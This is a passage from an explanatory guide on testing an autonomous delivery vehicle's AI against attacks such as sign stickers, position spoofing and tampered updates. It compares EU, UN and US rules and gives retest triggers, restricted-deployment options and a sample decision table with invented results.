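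Article 15 will not apply directly to the delivery vehicle if it needs approval as a road vehicle. The AI Act leaves most requirements for such vehicles to vehicle law, though the Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly and requires equivalent AI safety rules for it by August 2028. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

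The three sets of rules treat the delivery vehicle's example threats differently. The last column shows what Article 15 would require if it applied:

| Threat | US defence guide | Vehicle approval | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | Lists evasion attacks | Not on the standard list | Names adversarial examples |
| Slow position spoofing | Not among the AI threats listed for systems in use | Lists false satellite messages | Covered only by the general duty to resist attacks |
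| Tampered model update | Lists supply-chain attacks and model poisoning | Lists tampered updates and stolen signing keys | Covered by the general duty; also names model poisoning |

None of them requires a test as specific as 300 approaches with the most effective sticker pattern, so the delivery company has to set that requirement itself. If it buys the vehicle, the contract also has to give it access to the manufacturer's test results.

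### When to test again

An approval applies to a particular version of the vehicle in particular conditions. Under the US guide, adding a model to an approved system usually does not require a new authorisation, but a change in the level of risk should. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must report any change that affects cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether to require more tests.

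When Article 15 takes effect, most systems already on the EU market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This avoids retesting every existing product at once, but gives providers a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one could be better.

The delivery company needs more precise triggers:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New detector, or a new conversion to smaller numbers | Model attacks, backdoor checks and whole-vehicle tests |
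| New or moved sensor | Attacks on that sensor and on fusion, with calibration errors |
| New tracker, voting rule or alarm threshold | Closed-loop tests, including false objects and false alarms |
| New streets, season or operating hours | The worst attacks in the new conditions |
| Higher speed | All tests that depend on stopping distance |
| New data supplier or labelling contractor | Provenance and poisoning checks |
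| Newly published attack or much stronger AI model | Revised threat scores, then tests of the affected parts |
| Incident, near miss or unexplained rise in alarms | Replay of the event, then live tests |

Raising the speed from 10 to 15 m/s would increase the braking distance from 10 to 22.5 metres, so a sticker that was harmless at the lower speed could become dangerous. A newly published attack may matter just as much, even if the vehicle has not changed. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and check whether their protections still work against new threats.

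Frequent updates can make full retesting impractical. The 300 stop-sign approaches take 15 hours of track time, so testing a new detector every month would take 180 hours a year for that requirement alone, compared with 60 hours for four updates a year. The company could run its saved attacks in simulation on every version, group detector changes into fewer releases and repeat the full track test for each release. If an update changes only the parcel lock and tests show that the update can't affect driving, the earlier results still apply.

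### Between yes and no

A company that can't justify full deployment may be able to justify a limited one. It could restrict the vehicle to certain streets, hours, weather or speeds, require human supervision, or start with a few vehicles. Each restriction has to address a weakness that the tests found or a gap in what they covered.

Restricting the vehicle to a limited area can keep it off streets where LiDAR positioning is unreliable. But a small area with fixed routes makes the vehicle more predictable, giving someone more time to prepare an attack at a junction.

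Driving at 5 m/s shortens the braking distance and makes collisions less severe. It doesn't help against every attack, since one of the stop-sign attacks described earlier worked only at the lowest speed tested. The team therefore has to test the system at 5 m/s too.

Human supervision works only if the person has time to act. A remote operator who needs five seconds to connect can't prevent a collision that is three seconds away. Someone inside the vehicle can act faster, but the vehicle may not start braking until it is 10 metres from a pedestrian. If the supervisor waits to see whether it brakes, there is no distance left in which to react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the supervisor needs 25 metres, so a supervised vehicle should start slowing when it is farther away than that. A malicious update to the whole fleet could also overwhelm remote operators. If ten operators supervise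 500 vehicles, each could have 50 vehicles needing help at once.

The law affects which of these options are available. The US guide allows authorisation with conditions. The EU's 2026 amendment lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in road vehicles and machinery under an agreed plan. Regulation 155 has no comparable trial approval, so the delivery company might have to apply its own restrictions to a vehicle that already has full approval.

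The company's decision might look like this, using invented results:

| Result | What it supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed stops in 300 daytime approaches with the worst sticker pattern | A failure rate of at most about 1% for that pattern in the daytime conditions tested | Allow daytime driving |
| No missed stops in 30 approaches at night | A failure rate of at most 9.5%, well above the 1% limit | No night driving until another 270 approaches are clean |
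| Two lane departures in 600 spoofing attacks, both among tall buildings | Too many failures to show that the vehicle meets the limit of 1 in 200 | Keep a supervisor in the vehicle, avoid those streets and repeat the test elsewhere |
| No test of LiDAR spoofing | Nothing about that attack | Drive at no more than 5 m/s until the test is done |
| The red team could not install a false model | One team failed under the test conditions | Send each update to five vehicles first |

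If the team excludes the streets where the two lane departures occurred, it needs to run 600 new spoofing attacks on the streets that remain. It can't count the other 598 attacks as a test with no failures, because it chose which streets to exclude after seeing where the failures occurred, and other streets may have the same weakness.

A manager who does not benefit from an early launch should sign the decision. It should list the residual risks and have an expiry date. The first approval might cover five vehicles for 75 days. At eight hours a day, they would drive a total of 3,000 hours, enough to check the limit of one needless stop in 1,000 hours. The company would learn very little about attacks in that time, because there might not be any. It would still need to complete the night, spoofing and LiDAR tests before extending the approval to the whole fleet.
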